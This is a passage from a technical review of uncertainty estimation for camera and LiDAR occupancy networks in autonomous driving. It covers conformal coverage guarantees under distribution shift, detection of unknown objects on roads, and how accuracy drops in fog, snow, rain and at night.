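A single frame of the SemanticKITTI grid has 256 × 256 × 32 voxels, or about 2.1 million. That is far more than 999, but the voxels' calibration scores are not independent, because they all depend on the same images and depth estimates. If the network places a parked car a metre too far away, it gets most of the car's voxels wrong at once. A hundred such errors contain little more information than one, and the next frame will probably repeat them.

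The counting argument does not hold for these voxels, because voxels from one new frame resemble each other more than they resemble the calibration voxels. Fifty frames from two drives would contain about 105 million voxels. With that many voxels, the formula would imply that the cut-off is almost exact, although the data measure the network's performance on only two drives.

One remedy is to calibrate on larger units. In *Predictive Semantic Safety*, Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026) predict how objects will move near a simulated four-legged robot. They treat each complete trajectory as one example and score it by its largest error over all listed objects and times. They use 1,000 trajectories to calibrate an error margin, with an error rate of 5%. If a new trajectory comes from the same source, there is at least a 95% chance that all its errors stay within the margin.

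The same approach could give an occupancy network one score per drive, such as the share of person voxels it missed. This would require many separate drives, but nuScenes has only 1,000 short scenes, including those used for training. Using the worst error as the score also produces wide margins.

### α-OCC: first filled, then named

α-OCC includes a hierarchical conformal method that Su and colleagues designed for the rare classes in occupancy maps. The method first classifies each voxel as filled or empty, then builds label sets for the filled voxels only.

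The first step relies on their observation that networks tend to spread probability over many classes when they encounter a rare one. With p₁ as the probability of "empty" and p₂ to p_M as the probabilities of the other classes, the score is

s = p₁ log(p₁ / ε) + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_M log p_M

where ε is a small constant. This has the form of a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The reference has ε for "empty" and 1 for every other class, so it is not a true distribution. The score can also be written as p₁ log(1/ε) − H, where H is the entropy. It falls when "empty" becomes less likely or when the probabilities are more spread out. Here are two invented voxels, with ε = 0.001 and natural logarithms:

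| Voxel | "Empty" | Other classes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | One class with 0.20 | 5.03 |
| B | 0.80 | Four classes with 0.05 each | 4.75 |

An ordinary network would call both voxels empty. With a cut-off of 4.9, α-OCC marks B as filled and leaves A empty.

For each chosen rare class, the method sets a cut-off so that the desired share of that class's calibration voxels counts as filled. A new voxel counts as filled if its score is below the cut-off of at least one rare class. Since the score doesn't depend on the class, this amounts to applying the highest cut-off to every voxel. If that cut-off was set for people, it also applies to walls and roads.

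The second step gives each filled voxel a set of labels, using the score 1 − p and a separate cut-off for each class. Su and colleagues compute these cut-offs only from calibration voxels that passed the first step, so the overall coverage is the product of the coverages of the two steps. If 90% of person voxels count as filled and 90% of those have "person" in their set, the overall coverage is 81%. For classes outside the rare group, the method measures how many voxels pass the first step. If only 60% of tree trunk voxels pass, their overall coverage cannot exceed 60%, whatever label sets the second step produces.

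The main result is for people in SemanticKITTI, using VoxFormer with Depth-UP. Occupied recall, the share of person voxels that the map marks as filled, rose from 20.69% to 30%, a relative gain of 45%. The map still marks the other 70% as empty. IoU fell from 45.85% to 44.38%, a relative loss of 3.2%. Su and colleagues report 3.4%, which is the loss from 45.94%, the method's IoU at 21.75% recall.

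Lowering any threshold for "filled" would find more people, but the KL score kept IoU higher than two simpler scores did at the same recall. Some of the voxels labeled "person" were empty because of the ghost trails in SemanticKITTI's labels.

Su and colleagues assess the label sets with two measures. The coverage gap is the average absolute difference between each class's coverage and its target. The set size is the average number of labels per voxel, not counting "empty".

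| Network and dataset | Measure | Standard | Class-conditional | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxFormer, SemanticKITTI | Coverage gap | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| | Set size | 1.53 | 1.71 | 1.13 |
| OccFormer, SemanticKITTI | Coverage gap | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| | Set size | 0.10 | 3.42 | 0.94 |
| VoxFormer with Depth-UP, KITTI-360 | Coverage gap | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| | Set size | 13.24 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

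The largest reduction in set size is 92%, from 13.24 to 1.12 labels on KITTI-360. This is relative to the standard method, a weak baseline because it missed its class targets there by 62 points on average. Compared with the class-conditional method, the reduction is 26%. On a version of nuScenes with occupancy labels, it is only about 7 to 11%.

The average set size of 1.13 also makes the predictions seem more precise than they are, because it covers all voxels and most of them get no labels. If VoxFormer's IoU on SemanticKITTI stayed near 44%, the first step could have marked at most about 16% of voxels as filled. The sets in those voxels would then contain at least seven of the 19 possible labels on average, so a planner would know that something is there but often couldn't tell what it is.

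The coverage targets were also lenient. Su and colleagues set each class's allowed error rate at 0.86 times the network's original rate, so if a network originally missed 90% of person voxels, the guarantee would still allow it to miss 77%. A much stricter target would produce larger prediction sets and more false obstacles. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) states that conformal prediction "can certify but not overcome the limits of the underlying model".

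The way the data are split may also affect coverage. For SemanticKITTI, Su and colleagues randomly split one validation set into 30% for calibration and 70% for testing, so similar frames from the same drive could be in both parts. For KITTI-360, they used the dataset's separate validation and test parts, and the hierarchical method's coverage gap was 0.10, compared with 0.04 on SemanticKITTI. The datasets differ in other ways, but the larger gap is consistent with coverage weakening even between recordings of ordinary driving.

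### Exchangeability and the edge of the ODD

The counting argument requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. This is a weaker condition than independence. For example, cards drawn from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

If all calibration drives come from inside the ODD, the coverage guarantee may not hold outside it, because data from outside cannot be assumed to be exchangeable with the calibration data. Suppose 10% of true labels score above the cut-off in clear weather, but 40% do in fog. Coverage in fog is then 60%, while the software still treats the sets as 90% reliable. The drop may not show up as larger sets, because a network can give a wrong label high probability and most other labels very little.

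Much smaller changes can also reduce coverage. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) used nuScenes to test a simple forecast of vehicle movement that assumes constant speed and heading. With a cut-off calibrated on straight driving, coverage on turns was 66.9% instead of the intended 90%. Turning is an ordinary part of driving, so this shortfall was not caused by leaving an ODD.

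*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) points out that coverage can fall below the target when only the mix of familiar conditions changes. If 90% of the calibration data are dry scenes with 92% coverage and the rest are rainy scenes with 72%, the average is 90%. On a rainy day, coverage is 72%, even if rain is inside the ODD and was common in training.

Conversely, a robotaxi may leave its permitted district for streets just like those in the calibration set. The proof of the coverage guarantee no longer applies, but actual coverage could stay at 90%, so a loss of coverage is not the same as an ODD exit.

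Many published tests cannot reveal the problem because they draw calibration and test data from the same pool. For example, *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) reports coverage above its 90% target on Waymo driving data. It drew both sets at random from one part of the dataset, so the result confirms that the method works under its assumptions. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) instead tested a detector on a different driving dataset from the one used in training, and the detector recovered fewer objects.

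### What the corrections need to know

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate with labelled data from the new conditions, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) suggests for medical images. A manufacturer could do this before extending an ODD to fog, but it would not help a vehicle that enters fog unexpectedly.

Weighted conformal prediction gives more influence to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. It weights each example by how common its input is in the new conditions divided by how common it was in calibration. Engineers can estimate this ratio from unlabelled data. The method requires that the relation between inputs and labels stay the same and that the new conditions overlap with the old ones. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that no calibration-based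 method can guarantee coverage without this overlap.

In that case, the weighted method should abstain by returning every label. With an error rate of 10%, it does so once the new example holds more than 10% of the total weight. If 999 calibration examples have a weight of 1 each, the new one needs a weight above 111. Abstaining could serve as a warning, but only if the estimated ratio is large enough for unfamiliar inputs. Estimating the weights therefore runs into the same problems as detecting OOD inputs, such as feature collapse. A camera knocked slightly out of line is even harder to detect because its images look ordinary. The correct voxel labels for those images have changed, but the method would continue to give confident answers.

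Robust methods widen sets or margins enough to withstand any shift up to an assumed size. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), only the robust version reached its 80% target after a shift. On turning vehicles in nuScenes, a shift-aware version raised coverage from 66.9% to 90.5%. Engineers can estimate the size of a shift they have data for, but there is no obvious limit on how different conditions outside the ODD may be.

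Adaptive conformal prediction, developed by Gibbs and Candès, makes no assumption about the new conditions. It adjusts the error rate after each prediction:

α_next = α_now + γ × (α_target − miss)

"Miss" is 1 if the set left out the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) explains that coverage is correct over long intervals for any data. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the error rate by 0.9 percentage points. After 12 misses in a row, the rate is below zero and the set contains every label. At three updates a second, this takes four seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 56 m.

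*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) speeds up the response to dangerous errors by weighting each miss by its cost. Both versions need to observe the true outcome soon after each prediction. A vehicle can do this when it forecasts another car's path, because it soon sees where the car went, but it may never find out what was behind a parked van. A long-run average can also hide a dangerous period, since an hour at 80% coverage and an hour at 100% average to 90%.

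Conformal tests for shift don't need true labels. They compare an unfamiliarity score for a new frame, such as one based on OCCUQ's feature density, with the scores of the calibration frames:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (N + 1)

If nine of 999 calibration frames score at least as high as the new frame, its p-value is 0.01. If the frames are exchangeable, a p-value this low occurs at most 1% of the time, so a run of low values suggests that conditions have changed. But consecutive frames are similar, so a test that treats them as independent will raise too many false alarms.

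The test also limits false alarms but not missed changes. If fog does not affect the score, the test will not detect it. When the test detects a change, this is evidence that the data differ from the calibration set, which can happen while the vehicle is still inside its ODD.

### Combining robots' maps

Mahajan, Raghavan and Johansson (2026), in *Finite-Sample Conformal Coverage Recovery via Fusion under Degraded Local Guarantees*, use several robots to restore a weakened coverage guarantee. Each robot maps part of a building with LiDAR and produces a conformal set for each location. The set can contain "free", "occupied", both or neither, and an empty set always counts as an error. A robot's sets may contain the true label less often than the target rate because its scans are correlated over time and the surroundings change along its route.

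The robots share e-values. An e-value against a label is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the label is true, so a true label can get a value of 5 or more at most 20% of the time. Each robot recalibrates its threshold so that it rejects the true label at most 4% of the time, which is the 20% error rate divided among five robots. It sends an e-value of 1/0.04, or 25, when it rejects a label, and 0 when it doesn't or has no data nearby. The receiving robot averages the five values and excludes the label if the result is at least 5. One rejection is enough, because 25/5 = 5. The 20% limit holds even if the robots' errors are correlated.

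In simulations with five robots and a coverage target of 80%, the results depended on how many neighbours could communicate:

| Network | Coverage | Locations decided | No data nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring (each robot has two neighbours) | 99.0% | 43.6% | 17.4% |
| Mesh (all robots connected) | 97.6% | 84.8% | 1.7% |

Coverage is high partly because a set with both labels always counts as correct. Where the robots assigned a single label, it was correct about 98% of the time.

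The proof assumes that each robot has a correct upper limit on its own error rate in the current conditions. Mahajan and colleagues estimate this limit using labelled data from the next part of the route, which also contains the test locations. The method can therefore handle changing conditions if the robots can get new labels. If five cars entered fog with the same network and an outdated error rate, they could all exclude the true label, and fusing their maps would not restore the guarantee.

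### When a missing prediction means "anywhere"

Kim and colleagues address a simpler failure, in which the prediction model returns nothing usable. Their system then assumes that the object could be anywhere, instead of treating it as absent. During calibration, they likewise give any trajectory with a missing prediction an infinite score. With 1,000 trajectories and an error rate of 5%, the cut-off is the 951st smallest score. If 50 or more trajectories have missing predictions, the cut-off is infinite, and the system assumes that every object could be anywhere.

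The robot can keep using an earlier prediction while it remains valid. Otherwise it performs an emergency response, which the guarantee does not cover. In 150 simulated episodes with hazards such as falling ceiling fixtures and toppling stacks, the robot avoided collisions in 149 with the conformal margin and 148 without it. A comparable controller that used only obstacles' current positions succeeded in 43.3% of episodes, so most of the benefit came from predicting the objects' motion.

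For an occupancy network, the equivalent rule would be to treat every voxel without a valid prediction as possibly filled. This would help if a camera stopped delivering images and the software detected the failure. In fog, however, the network still outputs probabilities for every voxel, so the rule does not apply.

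## Does occupancy uncertainty pick out unknown objects?

An occupancy network gives every filled voxel one of the classes it learned in training, so it has no correct label for a sofa lying on the road. In *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) set up a test of how well networks detect such objects. The network, trained without labelled anomalies, outputs an anomaly score for each voxel as well as its usual map. The score should be high for voxels that belong to a type of object absent from training. Current scores pick out parts of many unknown objects, but they miss objects that the network leaves out of its map altogether.

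The sofa, like the turbine blade on the motorway, is out-of-distribution, but the network may still mark the right voxels as occupied, and the vehicle may still be inside its ODD.

### Painted objects and real ones

Recordings of strange objects on roads are rare, so Zhang and colleagues used an image generator to paint objects into photographs from SemanticKITTI and KITTI-360. The generator also produces a mask of the object's pixels. They estimated the depth of each pixel with a depth network, then converted the estimates into real distances using a regression fitted to LiDAR measurements at randomly chosen points. They turned the masked pixels into 3D points and added these to the original labels as voxels. Finally, they traced rays from the camera through the grid to work out occlusion.

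Three people reviewed more than 30,000 generated images. They rejected poor pictures, implausible placements and objects that were not anomalous, such as wheeled bins beside a pavement. This left 500 test images in each of two datasets, VAA-KITTI and VAA-KITTI-360, with 26 categories of anomaly. The streets resemble those in the training data, so the added object should be the main novelty. However, no LiDAR measured these objects, so their labelled positions inherit the errors of the depth estimate, which covers only the side facing the camera. A detector might also react to traces left by the image generator instead of the unfamiliar object.

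A third dataset, VAA-STU, contains real objects. It is drawn from *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025), a LiDAR and camera dataset recorded on public roads. In 68 of STU's 70 sequences with anomalies, the team placed objects such as chairs and a computer monitor on quiet roads. The other two sequences show objects they came across while driving. The team checked that none of these objects appeared in the training labels. VAA-STU consists of two STU sequences converted into voxels, with 578 test images. Networks trained on SemanticKITTI run on it without retraining, so the cameras and streets are new to them as well as the objects.

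### Counting near misses

The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged voxels that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous voxels that the detector flags. Lowering the alarm threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision.

Zhang and colleagues use a regional version that enlarges the labelled object by a tolerance radius of 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 m, which is four, five or six voxels. If a network detects a box but places it 1 m too far away, every flagged voxel counts as a false alarm with a radius of 0.8 m, but as correct with a radius of 1.2 m.

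A larger radius raises the score even if the detector stays the same. A 0.8 m sphere around a single voxel contains 257 voxels, and a 1.2 m sphere contains 925, where both distances are radii. More of the scene then counts as anomalous, so even a random ranking would score higher. Some tolerance is reasonable because camera networks can make large depth errors. But an error of 1.2 m to the side can wrongly place an object inside or outside the vehicle's path.

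### Why unknown objects become motorcycles

OccOoD, the detector that Zhang and colleagues introduced with the datasets, extends the camera network SGN with features from a bird's-eye view. For classes such as cars and people, it compares a voxel's class scores with the average for voxels of the same predicted class. For large surfaces such as roads and vegetation, it uses entropy with a lower weight. In one street scene, the network labelled a box on the road as a motorcycle, but the box's anomaly score was high.

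Other networks made similar mistakes with high confidence. CGFormer, for example, labelled animals and garbage bags as bicycles or motorcycles. The group's next paper, *ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), attributes this to a shortage of training examples. Eleven rare classes in SemanticKITTI, including bicycles and motorcycles, make up about 2% of the filled voxels. A network trained on few motorcycles learns a poor boundary for the class, so unknown objects can fall inside it.

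ProOOD adds a prototype for each class, which is a running average of the features of voxels with that true label:

new prototype = old prototype + 0.05 × (average features in the current batch − old prototype)

After 14 updates, about half of the old prototype remains. ProOOD uses the prototypes only after a warm-up (750 training steps for SGN). It ignores a class's prototype while that class's features still vary too much.

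ProOOD then uses the prototypes to help build the map. For voxels that are hidden from the camera but probably filled, it adds a blend of prototypes to the features, giving the most similar prototype the most weight. It also treats a voxel as possibly belonging to a rare class if its cosine similarity to a rare class's prototype is above 0.3 and the best match leads the second best by more than 0.1. For these voxels, ProOOD adds information from the rare prototypes to the features and trains an extra output. Another training loss pulls each voxel's features towards the prototype of its own class and away from the others.

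With these changes, SGN's mIoU for rare classes on the SemanticKITTI test set rose from 3.48% to 4.35%, a relative gain of about 25%, but the network still recognises rare classes very badly. The mIoU over all classes rose from 14.01% to 14.51%. The changes slowed SGN only slightly, from 7.6 to 7.0 frames per second.

### Three distances and a maximum

ProOOD's anomaly score, EchoOOD, needs no further training. It measures how far a voxel lies from what is typical of its predicted class:

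distance = 1 − cosine similarity(voxel, reference)

It computes three such distances:

| Score | Compared for the voxel | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Local logit | Class scores | Average of all voxels in the scene with the same predicted class |
| Local prototype | Features | Average of the confident voxels in the scene with that class |
| Global prototype | Features | The class prototype from training |

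EchoOOD rescales each distance to run from 0 to 1 within the scene, then takes the largest of the three. A sofa voxel labelled "car" with rescaled distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 scores 0.8. The global prototype matters most when the sofa is the only "car" in view, because both local averages then come from the sofa itself and comparing the voxel with them reveals little. Taking the maximum means that one large distance is enough to flag a voxel, but one noisy distance can also cause a false alarm.

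The rescaling makes the score hard to use as a monitor because at least one voxel in every scene gets a score of 1, even on an ordinary road. EchoOOD can still rank the voxels within a frame, but its scores do not indicate whether the frame contains an unknown object. To build an alarm for unknown objects, an engineer would have to use the distances before rescaling and measure how often they trigger the alarm on ordinary drives.

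### Results on the three datasets

*ProOOD* compares these methods, using OccOoD's anomaly score for plain SGN:

| Dataset | Method | Regional AUPRC, 0.8 m | Regional AUPRC, 1.2 m | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA-KITTI | SGN | 8.22% | 22.93% | 60.51% |
| VAA-KITTI | OccOoD | 10.80% | 23.42% | 61.96% |
| VAA-KITTI | ProOOD on SGN | 27.86% | 62.65% | 64.31% |
| VAA-KITTI-360 | SGN | 13.27% | 52.99% | 47.27% |
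| VAA-KITTI-360 | OccOoD | 14.26% | 54.35% | 47.84% |
| VAA-KITTI-360 | ProOOD on SGN | 14.56% | 57.50% | 46.91% |
| VAA-STU | SGN | 2.91% | 11.32% | 64.51% |
| VAA-STU | OccOoD | 3.05% | 11.39% | 65.37% |
| VAA-STU | ProOOD on SGN | 7.98% | 24.21% | 62.11% |

On VAA-KITTI, ProOOD's regional AUPRC at 0.8 m is more than twice OccOoD's. The OccOoD paper reports a higher figure for its own method, 17.15%, but ProOOD would still lead by almost 11 points. Most of the gain comes from the new score, EchoOOD. With OccOoD's scoring method, the retrained network reaches 14.47%, compared with 8.22% for plain SGN. Switching to EchoOOD adds another 13.4 points.

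A more accurate map does not guarantee better detection. VoxDet has a higher mIoU than SGN on SemanticKITTI (17.77% against 14.01%), but with OccOoD's scoring method its detection score on VAA-KITTI is only 4.57%. ProOOD raises this to 21.95%.

The advantage almost disappears on VAA-KITTI-360, where ProOOD leads OccOoD by 0.3 points at 0.8 m. ProOOD's AUROC of 46.91% is slightly worse than guessing. Yet its regional AUPRC with a 1.2 m tolerance is 57.50%, and even plain SGN reaches 52.99%. These AUPRC values do not mean that the detectors find half of the unknown objects. The published comparisons do not include a random ranking, which would show how much of the score comes from the tolerance alone.

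On the real objects in VAA-STU, ProOOD again more than doubles OccOoD's regional AUPRC, but only to 7.98%. Its AUROC is lower than either alternative's.

### How AUPRC and AUROC can disagree

Ordinary entropy also beats EchoOOD on AUROC. On VAA-KITTI, with the same ProOOD network, entropy has an AUROC of 66.24% and a regional AUPRC of 7.38% at 0.8 m, compared with 64.31% and 27.86% for EchoOOD. The two measures reward different parts of the ranking, as an invented scene with 10 anomalous and 10,000 normal voxels shows:

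| Detector | Position of the anomalous voxels | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four above all normal voxels, six below 8,000 of them | 52% | About 40% |
| B | All ten below 1,000 normal voxels | 90% | About 0.5% |

AUROC gives every pair of voxels equal weight, so the six anomalous voxels that detector A ranks low greatly reduce its score. AUPRC depends mainly on the top of the ranking, where detector A finds four anomalous voxels without a false alarm. Detector B ranks all ten anomalous voxels fairly high, but a monitor would have to flag 1,000 normal voxels before reaching the first anomalous one. EchoOOD behaves more like detector A, and entropy more like detector B.

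Detector B's problem can also occur on a large scale in real LiDAR data. In *ReinSeg*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested a detector that combines LiDAR with eight cameras on the STU validation sequences, which contain 87,499 anomalous points among 193.9 million. Its AUROC was 97.24%, but its average precision, a common estimate of AUPRC, was only 35.67%. At the threshold that finds 95% of the anomalous points, it also flagged 20.55 million normal points, which is 10.61% of all normal points and about 250 false alarms for each anomalous point it found.

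A planner that brakes for flagged voxels needs few false alarms, so AUPRC is more useful for it than AUROC. But a method can have a high AUPRC and still miss many voxels, and AUROC gives a rough indication of how many.

### An object missing from the map

OccOoD and ProOOD give every voxel that the network predicts as empty the lowest anomaly score in the scene. If the network misses an object completely, all of its voxels get this score, and no alarm threshold can separate them from voxels that really are empty.

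A rough calculation suggests this affects most anomalous voxels in VAA-KITTI. Suppose the network predicts 93% of the normal voxels as empty, about the share of empty voxels in SemanticKITTI. An anomalous voxel that it also predicts as empty ties with these 93%, and AUROC counts each tie as half, so the voxel contributes 46.5%. An anomalous voxel that it predicts as occupied ranks above the empty ones and contributes between 93% and 100%. For the average to be 64.31%, the network must predict between 62% and 67% of the anomalous voxels as empty. By the same reasoning, ProOOD's 46.91% on VAA-KITTI-360 is close to what a network would get by predicting almost all of them as empty.

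The network may overlook fewer than two thirds of the objects. If it places a box two voxels too far away, it leaves the labelled voxels empty and fills their neighbours, and the regional AUPRC may still count the filled neighbours as correct. Errors in the estimated positions of the painted objects have the same effect.

The OccOoD paper also tested what happens without the rule for empty voxels:

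| Dataset | Empty voxels | Regional AUPRC, 1.2 m | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAA-KITTI | Scored like the others | 14.86% | 76.59% |
| VAA-KITTI | Given the lowest score | 31.83% | 65.50% |
| VAA-KITTI-360 | Scored like the others | 35.17% | 36.72% |
| VAA-KITTI-360 | Given the lowest score | 46.28% | 47.90% |

On VAA-KITTI, the rule doubles the regional AUPRC because it removes false alarms from uncertain empty space, but the AUROC falls by 11 points. This drop suggests that the rule also discards useful information about voxels the network wrongly predicted as empty. On VAA-KITTI-360, the rule improves both measures, so scoring empty voxels does not reliably improve detection. OCCUQ's feature density also covers empty voxels, but these comparisons do not include it.

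*ProOOD* reports this problem in its examples of failures, where the network leaves a small object out of the map and misses another that is far away, without raising an alarm for either. Small objects are common in this task. Most anomalies in STU are less than 1 m high, or under five voxels.

The anomaly score therefore gives no warning when it would be most useful, which is when the map shows free road where the sofa lies and the planner has nothing to brake for. If the map contains the sofa as a "car", the planner can already steer around it or stop. A sign that the label is doubtful can still help with predicting motion, since a motorcycle may drive off while a box will not.

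### Checking against measured surfaces

A separate geometry check could catch some of these objects without classifying them. If LiDAR beams hit something well above the road in voxels that the map shows as empty, either the map or the measurement is wrong, and the vehicle can slow down. The check must first separate the road surface from the objects on it. Nekrasov and colleagues warn that methods for removing the ground depend heavily on their settings and miss many small objects. STU anomalies average fewer than 50 LiDAR points each, in scans of around 100,000.

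LiDAR networks can instead give an anomaly score to each measured point. This avoids the rule for empty voxels, because a point exists wherever a beam hit something. But a network can still assign an unknown object to a known class with high certainty, as in one STU example where it labelled a chair on the road as "other vehicle". An ensemble of three networks reached an AUROC of 86.74% on the STU test set but an average precision of 5.17%.

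Newer LiDAR methods do much better. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) compares each point with class prototypes, much as ProOOD does for voxels, and reaches an average precision of 14.99%. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reaches 61.31%, with an AUROC of 99.26%. It creates artificial anomalies by raising irregular patches of road in the training scans and trains the network to flag them, which makes the method partly a learned geometry check. It also adjusts the anomaly score for the imbalance between common and rare classes. On the validation set, removing this adjustment lowered average precision from 74.24% to 58.69%. Training only on unlabelled objects from the original scans, without the raised patches, gave 2.09% on the same set.

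These figures are not directly comparable with ProOOD's 7.98% on VAA-STU, which refers to voxels, allows for position errors and covers only two sequences. They also do not show that LiDAR finds nearly every object. When Li and colleagues grouped the flagged points into objects, they recovered 25.58% of the anomalies in the test set. Recovery requires the predicted and true points to overlap by at least half, so many of the other anomalies may still have been partly flagged. A simple baseline that uses the highest class score recovered slightly more, 26.14%, but produced far more false objects.

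Adding cameras to the LiDAR helped only modestly. ReinSeg raised average precision on the validation set from 30.02% to 35.67%, but a version with similar extra layers and no images reached 32.99%, so the images account for just under half of the gain. Li and colleagues' detector did much better on the same sequences with LiDAR alone.

A vehicle without LiDAR needs another source of geometry, which should be independent of the occupancy network. ProOOD depends on depth estimates from a separate network, which the paper names as the method's main limitation. If a geometry check used the same estimates, a depth error that hid an object from the map could hide it from the check too. Even with perfect depth, a check for raised surfaces would miss hazards with almost no height. Zhang and colleagues list oil spills among the anomalies a vehicle should detect, but a spill fills no voxels above the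 road.

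## Does occupancy uncertainty pick out unfamiliar driving conditions?

A sofa on the road affects a small part of the map, while fog, darkness or a dirty lens can affect all of it. To flag such conditions reliably, an uncertainty score would have to rise in real-world bad weather, at night, in new places and when a sensor fails, while the map is still good enough for the vehicle to act on. It would also have to stay low when a change is harmless, such as an unfamiliar style of street lamp. Bad conditions clearly make occupancy maps less accurate, but it is much less clear that uncertainty rises as accuracy falls, because most tests measured only accuracy.

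The flag has to rely on indirect evidence because a moving vehicle has no true labels to compare its map with. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) list four sources of this evidence: other sensors, knowledge of how the world behaves, consistency over time and the internal workings of the network. They add that engineers often specify the ODD incompletely and define it only through the data they collected. In that case, "unlike the training data" and "outside the ODD" mean the same thing by definition, so no one can test how well one predicts the other.

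### Simulated weather and faults

In the 2026 version of *OccStress*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues applied simulated weather and sensor faults to the inputs of ten occupancy networks on nuScenes, at three levels of severity. ALOcc, a camera-only network, has an mIoU of 44.0% on clean images. Its mIoU under five of the corruptions was:

| Simulated condition | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
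| Fog | 36.86% | 35.24% | 33.34% |
| Lost frames | 38.75% | 28.59% | 20.05% |
| Lost cameras | 36.09% | 26.58% | 20.61% |
| Darkness | 29.47% | 25.10% | 18.06% |
| Snow | 16.71% | 6.62% | 5.68% |

The most severe fog reduces ALOcc's mIoU by about a quarter, while even the mildest snow reduces it by more than 60%. A monitor would therefore have to react to snow milder than any in this test to warn before the map fails.

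A warning could be more useful in LiDAR fog. SDGOcc, which combines cameras and LiDAR, has an mIoU of 51.6% on clean data, which fell to 47.3% in light LiDAR fog, 36.5% in moderate fog and 12.1% in heavy fog. The simulation follows *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which multiplies the strength of each echo by e^(−2αR), where R is the distance to the surface and α describes the fog's density. With α = 0.02 per metre, an echo from 10 m keeps 67% of its strength and one from 50 m keeps 14%. If the fog would return a stronger echo than the weakened one from the surface, the simulation replaces the real point with a false one.

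*SelectOccFlow* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ALOcc with the same family of image corruptions and obtained similar averages: 35.3% in fog, 22.2% in darkness and 10.1% in snow. The two papers share an author. The similar averages suggest that the results are repeatable, but they are not evidence that the simulated snow is realistic.

The groups' results differ sharply for STCOcc, another camera network. Zheng and colleagues report an average mIoU of 21.1% in snow and 30.9% in darkness, while Wang, Luo and colleagues, who retrained the network with its official code, report 11.0% and 20.1%. On clean images the two versions scored almost the same, at 41.7% and 42.2%. The groups' ALOcc figures match, so the trained weights or the test set-up are a more likely cause than the corruptions. If the weights are the cause, two copies of one design can be almost equally accurate in clear weather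 while one is about twice as accurate as the other in snow. A score computed from the images alone would be the same for both copies.

Neither study measured the networks' confidence. OccStress does include an appendix on statistical uncertainty, but it concerns the precision of the reported averages.

### Real rain and real night

The nuScenes dataset contains real drives in rain and at night, and three related works report accuracy on these drives separately. *GAUSSIANOCC3D* (Doruk, 2025), a master's thesis, compares camera networks with networks that also use LiDAR. *VLMFusionOcc3D* (Doruk and Ates, 2026) adds modules to OccMamba, a network that uses both cameras and LiDAR, and *WeatherOcc3D* (2026) tests a different addition to the same network.

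| Network | Sensors | mIoU by day | mIoU in rain | mIoU at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurroundOcc | Cameras | Not given | 19.8% | 10.8% |
| OccFusion | Cameras | Not given | 18.9% | 10.0% |
| OccFusion | Cameras and LiDAR | Not given | 26.5% | 15.2% |
| GaussianOcc3D | Cameras and LiDAR | Not given | 27.1% | 15.9% |
| OccMamba | Cameras and LiDAR | 26.3% | 24.1% | 11.8% |
| OccMamba with VLMFusionOcc3D | Cameras and LiDAR | 27.8% | 29.3% | 17.3% |
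| OccMamba with WeatherOcc3D | Cameras and LiDAR | 27.1% | 27.3% | 15.7% |

Rain lowers the scores only slightly. SurroundOcc scores 19.8% in rain, close to the 20.3% that Wei and colleagues reported for all conditions together, and OccMamba scores 2.2 points lower in rain than in daytime. With either addition, OccMamba scores slightly higher in rain than in daytime.

At night, mIoU is roughly half as high, but darkness may not be the only reason. From rain to night, mIoU falls by 45% for SurroundOcc and 43% for OccFusion with LiDAR. LiDAR supplies its own light, so OccFusion's mIoU should have fallen much less if darkness were the whole cause. Some of the drop occurs because some classes are so rare in the night drives that they score zero, as Doruk points out. If four of sixteen classes dropped to zero for this reason, mIoU would fall by about a quarter even if the network did equally well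 on the rest. Rare classes cannot explain the whole drop, because OccMamba's IoU, which ignores classes, also falls from 36.8% by day to 12.6% at night. OccMamba may depend heavily on its cameras even for geometry, or the night drives may pass through more difficult places.

The nuScenes training data also includes night scenes, so these networks do badly in a condition that is not new to them. There is no strong reason to expect a measure of unfamiliarity to rise at night. Entropy might rise, but none of the three works reports it or any other confidence score by condition.

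GaussianOcc3D computes an entropy internally and uses it to smooth features on which the camera and the LiDAR disagree. Doruk credits this smoothing with part of the gain in rain, but the thesis does not report whether the entropy is higher in rain or at night. VLMFusionOcc3D instead adjusts the weight it gives each sensor using weather information from the vehicle's metadata, so it does not need to estimate the weather from its own uncertainty. All three works come from one research group, and independent tests could give different results.

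### Real fog and snow, without labels

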